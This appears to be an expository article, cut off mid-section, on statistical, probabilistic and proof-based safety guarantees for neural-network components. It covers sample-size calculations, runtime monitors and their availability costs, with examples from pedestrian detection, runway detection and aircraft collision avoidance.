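# Statistical safety guarantees for learned components: why they are weaker than proofs and probability bounds, and what they cost

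## Three kinds of safety guarantee and how they differ in strength

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. Most learned components are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs match a large set of examples. Engineers use learned components when nobody can write down the rules for a task, such as recognising a person in a photograph. The lack of written rules also makes these components hard to certify, because the classical way to show that software is safe is to compare it with its specification, and a learned component has at best a partial one.

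A safety guarantee for a learned component can take three forms. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that no failure occurs for any input in a stated set. A probabilistic guarantee is a bound on how often failures occur, and the bound is certain to hold given a stated model of the inputs. A chance constraint, also known as a statistical guarantee, is a claim that the failure rate is probably below a bound. It is only probable because the certifier's data may be unrepresentative by chance. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) ranks the chance constraint below the other two but argues that it is the only one currently achievable in practice.

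A network might receive images from a car's front camera and report whether a pedestrian is in view. It fails on an image when it misses a pedestrian or reports one who is not there. It always gives the same answer for the same image, but we can still speak of its probability of failure because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failures or when those inputs will turn up. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) recalls software experts some thirty years earlier who thought one should not speak of probability, because programs fail systematically. The argument from not knowing the inputs won out.

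The operational distribution describes how often each input occurs. For the pedestrian detector, it describes how often each street scene occurs in actual driving, with many empty roads, some crossings, and occasionally a child behind a parked van. The failure rate is the total probability, under this distribution, of the images the network gets wrong. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this is the same as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems.

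### The three guarantees as formulas

Write h for the network, h(x) for its answer on image x, and c(x) for the correct answer. A deterministic guarantee over a set X of images has the form

h(x) = c(x) for every x in X.

A proof guarantees that a property holds for every input in a region, rather than for some fraction of them. Verification tools can prove such properties for some networks by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once. The guarantee is absolute, but only inside the region that the proof covers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes this limit, along with the amount of computation required. A pedestrian detector poses a more basic problem, because a proof needs a mathematical description of c(x), and no formula defines the set of images that contain a pedestrian. *Report on NSF Workshop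 on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of formal verification, since properties that depend on meaning typically have no analytical form. Proofs about image networks therefore usually cover narrower properties, such as that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular photograph changes by a small amount.

For a probabilistic guarantee, let D be the operational distribution and let err(h) be the failure rate, the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) when x comes from D. The guarantee is

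err(h) ≤ p.

This formula quantifies over inputs weighted by frequency. Failures may exist, so long as they are rare enough in total.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, computed bounds of this sort for networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has only five inputs, which they assumed follow a Gaussian distribution. Their program cuts the input space into boxes, and a verification tool tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The Gaussian distribution gives the probability of each box. Adding the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes, and the program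 keeps cutting the most probable of them.

The program found that one network's probability of being safe was between 0.985 and 1.000. For another network it was between 0.923 and 0.972, so that network violates the property on between 2.8% and 7.7% of inputs from the assumed distribution. These ranges are correct whichever random samples the program draws, because it uses the samples only to decide where to cut.

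The method quickly becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues obtained gaps between the bounds ranging from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 gives almost no information. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more, at least one per pixel, and using the method would also require specifying the probability distribution of street scenes.

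The chance constraint avoids that last requirement. It needs samples from D but no formula for D. In the notation of Bensalem and colleagues, lightly simplified, it is

P( err(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The error bound ε is the largest failure rate that the guarantee allows. The failure rate, err(h), is a probability over the images that the car will encounter. The confidence parameter δ is the largest probability that the certifying data are unrepresentative and err(h) exceeds ε. This second probability is over the datasets that the certifier might have collected.

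The source of the outer probability depends on how engineers use the data. If they use it to build or adjust the component, h depends on the sample, so its failure rate varies from one possible sample to the next. If they freeze the component before testing it, err(h) is a fixed but unknown number, and only the test result is random. A component with a failure rate above ε then passes with probability at most δ. In both cases, δ limits how often the procedure ends in a false claim.

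*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) separates "uncertainty-in-the-world", about when failures will occur, from uncertainty in "beliefs-about-the-world", which arises in the assessment. In the chance constraint, ε represents the first kind of uncertainty and δ the second.

### Why each guarantee is weaker than the one before

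If the detector provably errs on no image in X, then its error probability err(h) is zero under any distribution on X, so err(h) ≤ p for every p. A deterministic guarantee therefore implies a probabilistic one.

A bound on the probability of failure does not imply that failures are impossible. If the detector fails only on people carrying a mattress, and such people appear in one image in ten million, its failure rate is 10⁻⁷. This is below a bound of 10⁻⁶, but the statement "no failure for any image in X" is still false. When inputs vary continuously, even a failure rate of zero does not rule out failures, because a single input can cause a failure and still have probability zero.

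Next, suppose that err(h) ≤ ε is certain. The bound then holds whatever test images are drawn, so the outer probability is 1, which is at least 1 − δ for every δ. The probabilistic guarantee therefore implies the chance constraint.

This implication does not reverse either. A certifier might accept any frozen detector that gets 2,995 random test images right, the test size required for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. A detector that fails on one image in 500 has twice the permitted failure rate, but it still passes with probability 0.998²⁹⁹⁵, or about 0.0025. The certifier would therefore announce a false bound for such a detector about one time in 400, even though the procedure satisfies the chance constraint.

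The guarantees are ordered by the strength of their conclusions, given the same X and D. The order partly reverses when we compare how much knowledge each one requires. The proof requires a precise description of X and of correct behaviour, but no frequencies, so a change in traffic cannot invalidate it unless images start to arrive from outside X. The probabilistic guarantee requires D in full, and if the assumed D is wrong, the bound may be wrong too. The chance constraint does not require knowledge of D. Statisticians call such a result distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any distribution.

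A statistical guarantee depends on the quality of its samples, and most such guarantees assume the samples are independent, meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution and carries no information about the next. Consecutive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, 2,995 frames cover about 100 seconds of driving, perhaps down one street past the same three people, and a detector that recognises them in the first frame will very likely recognise them in the last. Counting those frames as 2,995 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

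The fixed distribution must also match the operational distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that supplied the certifying data and the operational one, as when a car is tested in summer and driven in snow. If 1% of operational images are of a kind that never appeared in the test, and the detector fails on all of them, a certified failure rate of 0.001 becomes about 0.011. The certificate remains valid for the distribution that supplied its data, but not for the operational one. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes that probabilistic and statistical methods both rely on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice, and that both are brittle when distributions shift.

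### Two meanings of "chance constraint"

The term predates its use in machine learning and originally meant something stronger. It comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, where Charnes and Cooper (1959) used it for planning under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) described the approach as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits". For example, a reservoir operator might look for the cheapest schedule of releases that keeps the probability of a flood below 1%.

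Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, write the general form as

P( F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α,

where x is the decision, ξ stands for the uncertain data (the rainfall) and F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 means that the constraint holds. They describe it as a compromise with the demand that the constraint hold for all values of ξ, which could be too costly or impossible. There is one layer of probability here. With a failure defined as a violated constraint, the formula is a probabilistic guarantee with p = α.

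The second layer appears when the planner has to work from samples, as in many problems where the probability can't be calculated or the distribution of ξ is unknown. The planner draws a number of scenarios and looks for the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. An unlucky draw can produce a decision that breaks the original limit, so Nemirovski and Shapiro ask how many scenarios are needed for the decision to satisfy the chance constraint "with probability of at least 1 − δ". The chance constraint is itself a statement about probability, so the guarantee has what Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) call "two nested probability layers" in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey of control methods that work from data.

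Bensalem and colleagues call the two-layer statement a chance constraint, since it has the same form as the older kind if "err(h) ≤ ε" is treated as the constraint and δ as the α. The two differ in strength. A statement bounds a failure rate outright if the condition inside its outer probability is on a single outcome (this image, this year's flood), but only makes the bound likely if that condition is on a rate. From here on, chance constraint means the two-layer statement.

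Samari and colleagues consider the inner layer, the tolerated failure rate, the more troublesome of the two. They find it undesirable in some safety-critical applications because rare violations with grave consequences remain possible even when the certifying data were sound.

### How many failure-free trials it takes

The simplest way to obtain a chance constraint is to freeze the detector, test it on enough independent images from the operational distribution, and accept it only if it makes no mistakes.

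Suppose the failure rate is above ε. Then the detector gets a single random image right with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent images all right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The certifier wants this chance of wrongly accepting to be at most δ, so n must satisfy (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 2.9957 and the denominator is 0.0010005. The quotient is 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 images. For small ε, the denominator is almost exactly ε, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, which is close to 3, so n is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate one wants to claim.

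| Error bound ε | Trials at δ = 0.05 | Trials at δ = 0.01 | Trials at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 13,815,504 |

The number of trials grows as 1/ε but only as ln(1/δ). Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate, down a column, therefore requires ten times as many trials, while reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million, along a row, multiplies the trials by only 4.6. The same pattern holds for the more elaborate sampling methods in control, where Samari and colleagues remark that one can set the confidence parameter as low as 10⁻¹⁰ without a great increase in data. For small failure rates, Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that a sample size at least inversely proportional to the risk could be impractically large.

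Bishop and colleagues give a figure of 4,602 failure-free demands for a failure rate of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, one fewer than in the table. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely produces exactly this difference. More importantly, they assume that test cases arise with the same probabilities as in operation and that the oracle, which decides whether each answer is right, is perfect. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is usually a person who labels images, and if the labeller and the network both miss a half-hidden child, the test will count as a success.

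A test that allows no failures also rejects many good components. A detector with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing such a test on 2,995 images. The certifier can allow one failure, but must then test on 4,742 images to keep the same ε and δ.

### From the guarantee to the next input

The chance constraint is not directly about the next image, which is what a passenger cares about. A similar problem arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software that shuts the reactor down was required to have a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁴ per demand. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, and the regulators accepted the system on a revised figure of 10⁻³. But it was never clear how the plant's safety calculation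 should treat the remaining doubt, such as the other 1% when someone is 99% confident of the bound.

One answer is to assume the worst about it. Average over all the certifying data that the procedure might have drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ the data are sound, the failure rate is at most ε, and the next input causes a failure with probability at most ε. With probability at most δ the data mislead, and then the component might, for all the guarantee rules out, fail every time. Together,

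P(failure on the next input) ≤ (1 − δ)·ε + δ·1 = ε + δ − εδ.

The two parameters enter this bound symmetrically, so making ε very small does little to lower it if δ stays large. For example, a claim with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05 requires almost three million failure-free trials. The bound on the probability of failure in the next trial is still 0.050001, nearly all of which comes from δ.

Bloomfield and colleagues derived the same expression for a somewhat different situation, in which an expert holds a belief about a system and δ is the expert's doubt about that belief. In their example, an expert who needs a failure probability below 10⁻³ for the next demand, and plans to get there by arguing for the stronger figure of 10⁻⁴, must be 99.91% confident in the argument. A requirement of 10⁻⁵ needs more than 99.999% confidence. They doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence,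 or that others would believe them if they did.

The bound is often too pessimistic because it allows for a detector that fails on every image, which could not have passed a single test. If the certifier froze the detector before testing it, and its failure rate is q, the probability that it passes n trials and then fails on the next one is q(1 − q)ⁿ. Whatever the value of q, this is at most roughly 1/(2.7n), or about 10⁻⁷ for three million trials. Calculating this smaller figure requires details of the test, not just ε and δ. Other knowledge can also tighten the bound. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considered a backup argument that gives a weaker upper limit in case the main claim is wrong. With a backup limit of 0.01, the second term in the example shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues calculated the effect of operating experience when an expert starts out 99% sure that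 the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 0.0105 before any operation and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

A certifier can also choose a smaller δ, because the number of trials required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Setting both parameters to 10⁻⁶ takes 13.8 million trials instead of 3.0 million, and lowers the bound on the probability of failure in the next trial to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The extra trials reduce the risk of an unlucky sample, but not the risk that the test images did not represent the road or that the labels were wrong. For a learned component in an open environment, those last two risks probably account for most of the 5% doubt.

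### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

In the guarantee "failure rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the test procedure before the result is known. It means that at most 5% of the bad components tested will pass. It is not the probability that a detector that has passed is good enough. A buyer of an accepted component needs to know what share of accepted components are bad, and that depends on the mix of good and bad components tested.

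Suppose 1,000 candidate detectors are tested, of which 900 are bad and 100 are good. Each bad one passes with probability 0.05, and every good one passes. On average, 45 bad detectors and 100 good ones are certified, so about 31% of the certified detectors are bad even though nothing went wrong in the testing. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates had been bad, about half a percent of the certified detectors would have been bad, and with 990 bad candidates, 83% would have been.

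This setting is realistic for machine learning, where a team may train many versions of a network and submit each one until something passes. Testing 20 bad versions, each on fresh data, gives a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer who wants the original δ to cover the whole campaign has to divide it among the attempts. This adds fairly little data to each test, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Above all, the developer has to count every attempt, including the failed ones.

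A test result gives a probability that this particular component is safe only when combined with a prior, the probability that it was safe before the test. Confidence then means something different. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as a subjective estimate of the probability that it is true. They stress that such judgements are not frequentist measurements, which describe how often a procedure errs in repeated use. Both meanings are legitimate, so a certificate that states "95%" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one it uses.

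For conventional software, the prior can be favourable. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody tests a critical system without other information, because the way it was developed already gives reason to think it has few or no critical faults. They calculate that, given 95% confidence that it has none, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. The tables of Bishop and colleagues also show the benefit of such a prior. For the expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the worst-case figure after 100 failure-free demands is 0.00054. If the expert is also 90% sure that the system has no faults, the figure falls to 0.00008.

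That belief is hard to defend for a neural network. Safety engineers have a notion of "possible perfection" for software that is simple enough and that they have checked thoroughly enough. Bensalem and colleagues do not expect it to apply to learned models, whose failures are too easy to find. A pedestrian detector, for example, almost certainly fails on some images, so its certifier has to base the safety case on the failure rate alone.

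## A neural network with a runtime monitor: the argument that only a statistical guarantee is achievable

A pedestrian detector that sometimes fails can still be part of a safe system if something else catches its failures. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose to certify a network together with a runtime monitor, a check that runs during operation and rejects doubtful outputs. They seek a chance constraint for the pair and briefly explain why they don't seek a stronger guarantee. They consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible because of environmental uncertainty, meaning what nobody can know beforehand about the situations a system will meet and their frequency. They also say that probabilistic guarantees lack practical methods for obtaining tight bounds.

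Safety engineers have long used monitors. A monitor on a boiler compares the pressure with a written limit and raises an alarm when the pressure exceeds it. No such limit exists for a camera image, so a monitor for a pedestrian detector has to be learned from examples, as the detector was.

### A monitor made of boxes

When a network processes an image, its later layers produce a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the network has detected. In the design of Bensalem and colleagues, engineers record these features for many images, along with whether the network's answer was right. They group similar records into clusters and enclose each cluster in a box, which is a range of values for each feature. A box is good if it encloses correct answers and bad if it encloses wrong ones. In operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new image's features fall in a good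 box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one.

Each box b gets its own chance constraint,

P( err_b ≤ ε_b ) > 1 − δ_b,

where err_b is the probability that the box gives the wrong verdict on an image that falls inside it. For a good box, this is the probability that the network is wrong about the image. Another chance constraint covers the set of boxes as a whole. It limits how often the monitor misjudges whether a future image belongs to the known boxes, and the certifier would estimate it from how often recorded images fall inside them. Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of these bounds into a single guarantee to future work.

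If the monitor accepts only images in good boxes, and the error rate in each of those boxes is at most ε, then the error rate among all accepted images is also at most ε, because it is a weighted average of the boxes' rates. But every box's bound has to be true at once, and the probability that at least one is false can be as large as the sum of the δ_b. Splitting a total δ of 0.05 equally among 1,000 good boxes gives each a δ_b of 0.00005. Supporting ε = 0.001 in a single box then takes 9,899 images without an error, compared with 2,995 for one test of the whole system. If only one image in a million falls in some box, collecting 9,899 for that box takes about ten billion images. The images also have to be new, because the ones used to set a box's edges lie inside it by construction and are not an independent sample.

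Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, as one way to get the bound for a box. This would take even more images, about 1.5 million per box, to show with δ = 0.05 that the true error rate is at most 0.001 above the observed one.

A certifier who only needs the overall failure rate can ignore the boxes, freeze the network and monitor together, and test the pair on random images. Bounding each box separately is worthwhile only if the rest of the system needs a measure of the detector's reliability on the kind of image it has just received.

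### One image or all images

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish model-level statements, which cover all possible next inputs, from instance-level statements, which cover only the current input. They recommend a model-level statement if failures of the perception component are unrelated to failures of other components, and an instance-level statement if the failures are correlated.

Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and each misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 scenes. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million scenes. Now suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of scenes, and each sensor misses the pedestrian in 10% of those. Each sensor's overall failure rate is still 0.001. But even if the misses are independent during rain, both sensors fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of scenes. Multiplying the two model-level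 failure rates, though each is correct, would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of 100. An instance-level statement made during the rain would put each sensor's error near 0.1.

Instance-level statements are harder to support. Bensalem and colleagues would base them on local robustness, which is how consistently the network answers when its current input changes slightly. But a network can be consistently wrong, so robustness has to be combined with evidence that the original answer was right.

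### Which obstacles to a proof come from the environment

There are several arguments against a deterministic guarantee, and only some of them rest on environmental uncertainty. The clearest is that nobody can write down the set of street scenes a car will meet. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, observe that the limits of the operating domain are unknown beforehand. A proof would need a description of the images that can really occur. Describing every image a camera could produce is easy, since each pixel has a known range, but most of those images are meaningless noise, with no correct answer for a proof to refer to.

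Engineers can try to supply one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did so for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their domain consists of ranges for the aircraft's distance, its two approach angles and its roll, pitch and yaw, along with conditions such as clear daylight. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset fell within these ranges. They could not check the weather condition because the dataset does not record the weather. Faster computers would not solve these problems. The obstacle depends on the component, however. The collision-avoidance networks described earlier have only five numerical inputs, and engineers can state the range of each.

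Ambiguity is another obstacle. Bensalem and colleagues split a network's failure rate into three parts:

- **Estimation error** is the gap between the trained network and the best possible network of the same design.
- **Approximation error** is the gap between that best network and the best classifier of any kind.
- **Bayes error** is the error rate of the best classifier, and training cannot reduce it.

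The Bayes error is above zero when the true label is uncertain, for example when one person sees a pedestrian in a foggy image and another sees a post. If 2% of images are like this, and people split 70 to 30 over each, even the best classifier's output will differ from the label on 0.6% of all images, so no amount of training would reach ε = 0.001 measured against such labels.

The Bayes error is a weaker obstacle than it looks. The formula that Bensalem and colleagues use for the failure rate assumes one correct answer per input, which makes the Bayes error zero. The error appears only when labels vary for the same image, which may be due to the environment (fog that hides the pedestrian) or to the labelling. They note that better data collection can reduce it. A monitor can also reject ambiguous images, which replaces an irreducible error with a loss of availability, the share of the time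 that the system can do its job.

Computation also limits verification, independently of the environment. According to Bensalem and colleagues, verification methods that compute approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while practical networks have millions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe difficulties with scale and specification for the largest models, and proposes concentrating proofs on smaller parts of a system that have a checkable specification.

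Proving less at a time reduces the computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that runs a verification tool during operation, and only on the region that the system could reach in the next moments. The result is sound if each check finishes in time and the calculated region contains every state the system could reach. The second condition depends on the environment. For a car, it requires a reliable limit on where a child behind a parked van could be half a second from now. Even with a faster verifier, the argument of Bensalem and colleagues would therefore still hold for street scenes, but not for components whose surroundings engineers can describe.

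### Why data alone cannot remove δ

If a certifier relies on test data instead of a proof, no amount of data can turn a chance constraint into a bound that is certain. A system with failure rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is above zero for every p below 1. Suppose the certifier sees n successes and announces that the failure rate is at most b, where b is below 1. A system with a failure rate between b and 1 could have produced the same n successes, and for that system the announcement is false. So δ cannot be zero, however large n is.

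The probability δ that an unsafe system passes testing can be extremely small. A system with a failure rate just above 0.001 passes a million trials with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁵, which is negligible in practice. The argument shows that a certain bound differs in kind from one based on data, but the main practical risks are unrepresentative data and wrong labels, which δ does not cover.

Some kinds of extra knowledge do not help. If the certifier knows that a system is either perfect or fails at least 1% of the time, a bad system still passes 1,000 trials with a probability of about 0.00004. Certainty requires an assumption that lets a finite number of observations rule out every bad system. Three assumptions of this kind are:

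- The component has a finite list of possible inputs and always answers the same input in the same way, so that engineers can test every one.
- The output changes by no more than a known amount when the input changes slightly, so that each test also covers the inputs around it. A later section works out the price of this smoothness assumption.
- A mathematical model of the system and its random disturbances is correct, so that engineers can calculate a bound from the model instead of estimating it.

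The last of these often takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the system. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If B is 0.02 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%, with no δ. But checking that the expected value never rises requires the model. When engineers fit B to samples instead, the guarantee holds only with confidence 1 − δ over the sample set, as in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025).

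The certificate doesn't give the probability that its assumptions are wrong. If the smoothness limit or the model is wrong, the deterministic bound may be off by any amount.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers may be able to check an assumption during operation even if they cannot confirm it at design time. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. One neural network detects obstacles in a sonar image, another steers, and a separate component locates the pipeline. The team used a verification tool to prove that the vehicle neither loses the pipeline nor hits an obstacle. The pipeline locator was too complex to include in the proof, so they assumed that its readings are accurate to within a fixed error.

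They examine six of the assumptions behind the proof. Three must always hold: the vehicle starts from a state that the proof covers, it responds to commands as modelled, and the pipeline readings are accurate enough. The other three concern the obstacle detector and matter only some of the time. When the detector reports an obstacle, there must be one, and the reported distance must be roughly right. When it reports none, there must be none. (The formula in the paper swaps the conditions on false and missed detections, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The monitor ignores assumptions that are irrelevant at the moment, so it doesn't raise alarms over harmless violations.

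A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates. Because the vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails, the probability that all the relevant assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety. Two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9 hold together with a probability anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how they are related. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81, which is right only if the assumptions are independent. They are not independent in murky water, because one blurred sonar image can cause both a false detection and a wrong distance.

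In a follow-up, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which the combined confidence is close to the true probability of safety. The model behind the proof must account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, and a violated assumption must usually lead to a failure. In their example, a proof covers only sensors without noise, so almost every real reading violates its assumptions and the monitor raises an alarm nearly all the time. A narrow proof is easier to obtain, but it causes the monitor to reject more outputs in operation. The confidence figures come from monitors that engineers calibrated on data, so the combined system has a statistical guarantee even though it includes a proof.

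### What a monitor costs in availability

Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor can make any network safe by rejecting every input. That system would be useless, so an evaluation has to report both the residual hazard and the availability cost, two measures defined by Guerin and colleagues. In the simplest case, the residual hazard is the share of inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and the availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects its output.

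Dario and colleagues measured the trade-off for their runway detector. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, and counted a detection as correct only if the predicted rectangle closely matched the real runway. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They added three monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the stated ranges. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The third is a box monitor of the type described above, built from the features of correct detections.

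| Monitors in use | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Box monitor | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Position check | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Position check and box monitor | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch about half of the errors, but they also reject almost a third of all images unnecessarily. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the full set of monitors accepts, as the last column, calculated from the published figures, shows. The monitors reject 40.8% of all images and reduce missed errors to 10.5% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced them to 12.0%. Only the box monitor does clearly better than chance, since the detector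 is wrong on 38% of the images it rejects.

The property check is meant for unusual images, and Dario and colleagues also tested it on artificially damaged ones. With medium defocus blur, the detector erred on 42.1% of the images. The check caught all of these errors, but it also rejected every other image. With medium blur that imitates frosted glass, it missed errors on 32.7% of the images. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions, but conclude that the overall availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

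How much a rejection matters depends on what happens next. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a simpler, verified controller take over when the monitor raises an alarm. This works only if there is a safe action that does not need the rejected information. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but an aircraft about to land has to keep flying, and aborting the landing carries other risks. Guerin and colleagues allow for this by counting wrong rejections as a possible danger as well as an inconvenience.

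### Alarms with error bounds of their own

Engineers usually set a monitor's alarm threshold on past data, and the threshold may not suit new conditions. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for camera-guided robots that follow instructions. One monitor, set to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, raised them in 26.5%. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good by the study's estimate. Failure-detection scores can also be misleading. All 262 failures in the data were runs that hit a time limit, so a monitor could score well just by measuring how long a run had lasted. After a correction for length, one simple monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

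Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, bound the false-alarm rate without using past data. They monitor a barrier function B that a network has learned and that may be invalid. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1 + λd, where d is the latest change in B and λ is a non-negative weight fixed before that change is observed. If the barrier is valid, d is zero or negative on average, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With an alarm threshold of 20, a valid barrier therefore triggers a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, even though the monitor checks after every step and can stop at any time. Repeating an ordinary 5% test at every step would not guarantee this limit. The monitors in *Runtime Monitoring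 of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also use a threshold of 20.

This guarantee protects availability by limiting how often the monitor interrupts a system whose barrier is valid. It doesn't protect safety, because it doesn't limit how often an unsafe run ends without an alarm. Cao and colleagues have only experimental evidence on missed alarms. They ran a robot arm 180 times with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and stopped the arm at each alarm. The share of runs in which the arm left its permitted area fell from 46.11% to 10.56%. In some of the remaining cases the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm. The share of completed tasks fell only from 6.67% to 5.56%, but it had little room to fall because the faulty arm rarely completed tasks even without the monitor.

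This result came from a setting that favours early alarms and raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the limit kept at 10%, 22.22% of the runs were unsafe. No fault-free run raised an alarm.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, bound the other kind of mistake. They learn a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as moving at random between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. They give each move an interval of probabilities instead of a single value, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals. As long as the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the reported risk is never too low for the available observations. The method guarantees that the intervals converge to the true probabilities only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and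 only if the engineers chose the right set of states. In most tests the monitor's estimates were cautious, but it sometimes underestimated the risk when the model lacked some relevant variables. On the two largest models, which describe an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, all the methods gave results far from the ideal ones.

These bounds all treat the monitor's errors as random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls enough of a monitor's inputs can make a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical. There is then no error rate to bound, and the monitor cannot guarantee both safety and availability.

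## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: what a proof found that simulation missed

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a favourable case for a proof because a handful of numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, whereas nobody can list every street scene. Once per second, the system issues one of five advisories in response to a nearby aircraft, the intruder. Four are turns, to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The fifth, "clear of conflict", means that no turn is needed.

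The designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table, but the table is too big for an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw version at hundreds of gigabytes and a heavily thinned one at more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000.

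An early prototype uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine options). Each network has 6 layers of 50 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft.

### What a proof about one answer establishes

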